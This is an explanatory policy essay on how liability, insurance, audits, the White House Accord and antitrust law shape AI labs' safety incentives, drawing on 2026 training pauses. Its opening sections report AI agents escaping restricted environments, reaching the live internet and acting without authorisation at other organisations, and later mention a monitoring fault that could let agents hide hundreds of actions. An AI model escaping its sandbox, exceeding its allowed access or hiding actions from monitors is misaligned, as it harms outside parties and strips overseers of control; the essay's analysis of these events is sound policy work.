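Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Late in September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model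 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits.

Security concerns are the best explanation for OpenAI's training pauses. Agents that move freely between systems threaten OpenAI's own code and models as well as other people's, and the company resumed training once it had fixed the flaws it found. Conscience may also have contributed, since OpenAI moved its safety research to the new secure systems first, but it also needed that research before it could restart the rest.

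The company also had legal reasons for caution. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and any of them might sue. But no public evidence shows that fear of lawsuits led to the pauses.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A company that asks an agent to tidy its accounts doesn't want it to change the payroll. Even so, OpenAI gave up income it could have earned in October. The training pauses delayed its work but didn't take away that kind of income, because it could keep selling its existing models.

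A lab would show more restraint if it stopped profitable work that endangered only outsiders, before any of them noticed the danger. None of these cases is such a clear example. OpenAI says the August pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough, but the company still decides when that commitment applies.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer count harm that it would otherwise ignore. It needn't cover all the damage to change a decision. In the example of two firms choosing between an easy project and a hard one, a charge of well under half the damage was enough to redirect both firms.

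Liability is less effective at deterring very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a lab with $50 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a court would certainly hold it responsible. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the lab can expect to pay only $50 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $100 million a year to remove the risk, even though this would prevent ten times as much in expected damage.

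The effect of a new law also depends on whether it creates liability or only moves it. In Tsoy's model, shifting part of the agencies' liability to the lab changes only the fee, because the lab passes the cost back to them. Extra liability increases safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business and leaves less reason to invest in it.

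Insurance could help with the judgment-proof lab. If the law required the lab to buy $200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. The $100 million precaution would then be worth buying if the insurer inspected the lab and cut the premium once the precaution had removed the risk. But if the insurer charged the same whatever the lab did, the lab might take even less care than it would without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

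*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that have audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter rules. It also describes insurers that have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to add most where a company's own customers put little pressure on it, as with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, and less for faulty products and small risks, which the market already punishes.

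He therefore proposes a narrow requirement covering only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, which would have no rival to undercut. Ideally this would be a mutual, owned by the labs it insures, so that a disaster at one would cost the others money and each would have a reason to watch the rest. The law would also bar a lab from relying on a captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover itself.

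Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research. The main practical difficulty is setting a price, because insurers usually estimate risk from past losses and there are none for an AI catastrophe. In the worst case, neither insurance nor liability would compensate anyone, so they would affect a lab only beforehand, through premiums and inspections.

The US government may rely more on existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force will consider how current liability laws apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating several labs over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

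### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) argues that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was alarmed by how fast AI had advanced since the summer and by the attack on Hugging Face. He also wrote that commercial incentives could start "a race to the bottom".

He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each lab, with much the same access as employees.
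2. Labs in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards and their pace.
3. Governments would seek a worldwide agreement that included China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon followed. Amodei also wants strict limits on AI chip exports. He thinks regulating all US frontier labs is the most effective way to set the pace, because it would bind labs that are unwilling to cooperate.

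President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that they set at a meeting on 3 December:

| What each company agreed to have | Date |
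| --- | --- |
| Controls that monitor its models, for example for hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes faults | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that reviews the results | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text only says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the company's own board would decide what to do. Gan concluded that labs would gain as much from speed as before.

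Some legislators want to go further. Illinois now requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them.

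Outside auditors can find problems that a lab has missed. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several faults, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every fault that affected its production safeguards, but in October the two groups said they had not verified this. Auditors change a lab's incentives much more if they can come back to check, publish what they find or delay a release.

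Who pays the auditor also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor and charging the lab for the work.

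### When rivals agree to slow down

A lab falls behind if it alone takes precautions. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors. If two labs each have enough chips for 120 units of such work, a lab that monitors everything completes 100 units, while one that doesn't monitor completes 120. If both have to monitor everything, they stay level. A common rule can therefore remove the competitive disadvantage of a precaution without reducing the computing power it requires.

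But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, could apply to an agreement between labs to slow development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and the Accord signatories' promise to meet regularly to set standards may raise similar concerns, according to Crowell & Moring.

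Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between labs, because Gan's common rule is by definition the one that maximises the labs' joint profit, which is also how a cartel chooses its output. A court would have to decide whether the labs had delayed a model because it was dangerous or because the delay kept prices high. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour should cause less legal trouble than agreeing on a release date, because it doesn't directly hold back any release.

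Labs have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). If a government set the limits itself, the labs wouldn't need an agreement with each other, though they would certainly lobby over the details.

A limit on the pace of AI development wouldn't make a flattering chatbot less profitable than a candid one, and labs that could no longer compete on capability might compete harder for their users' time. Liability for a specific harm, or an audit that tests for it, can make the candid chatbot more profitable.

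### Objections to common rules

Rules can protect large companies from competition. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established labs could afford to comply with Amodei's proposals. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that work as a "moat". The reported Accenture contract illustrates the concern, since $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but few start-ups could afford it.

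Lawmakers could exempt developers below a certain size or level of computing power. That would protect most start-ups, but not one trying to overtake the leaders. The form of the limit also affects competition. If developers must prove safety before going beyond a fixed level of capability, the leader has to stop first and its rivals can catch up. Requiring everyone to slow down by the same proportion would preserve the leader's advantage.

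Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some people read Amodei's essay as marketing. Both are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they don't show that slowing down is a mistake, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

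Slower development would also delay useful products. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm depends on how long the delay lasts, and in Gan's main scenario even a delay of at most a year makes a catastrophe much less likely. Someone who already thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has much less reason to accept that delay.

Finally, strict rules could push AI development abroad. In Tsoy's model, such rules can cut a lab's profits so much that it leaves the market. Trump fears losing ground to China, and China's Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". A country can still regulate what companies sell to its residents, as Britain did when it got SpaceXAI to restrict Grok there. It has much less control over research in a foreign data centre, and that research can also harm outsiders, as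 OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face.
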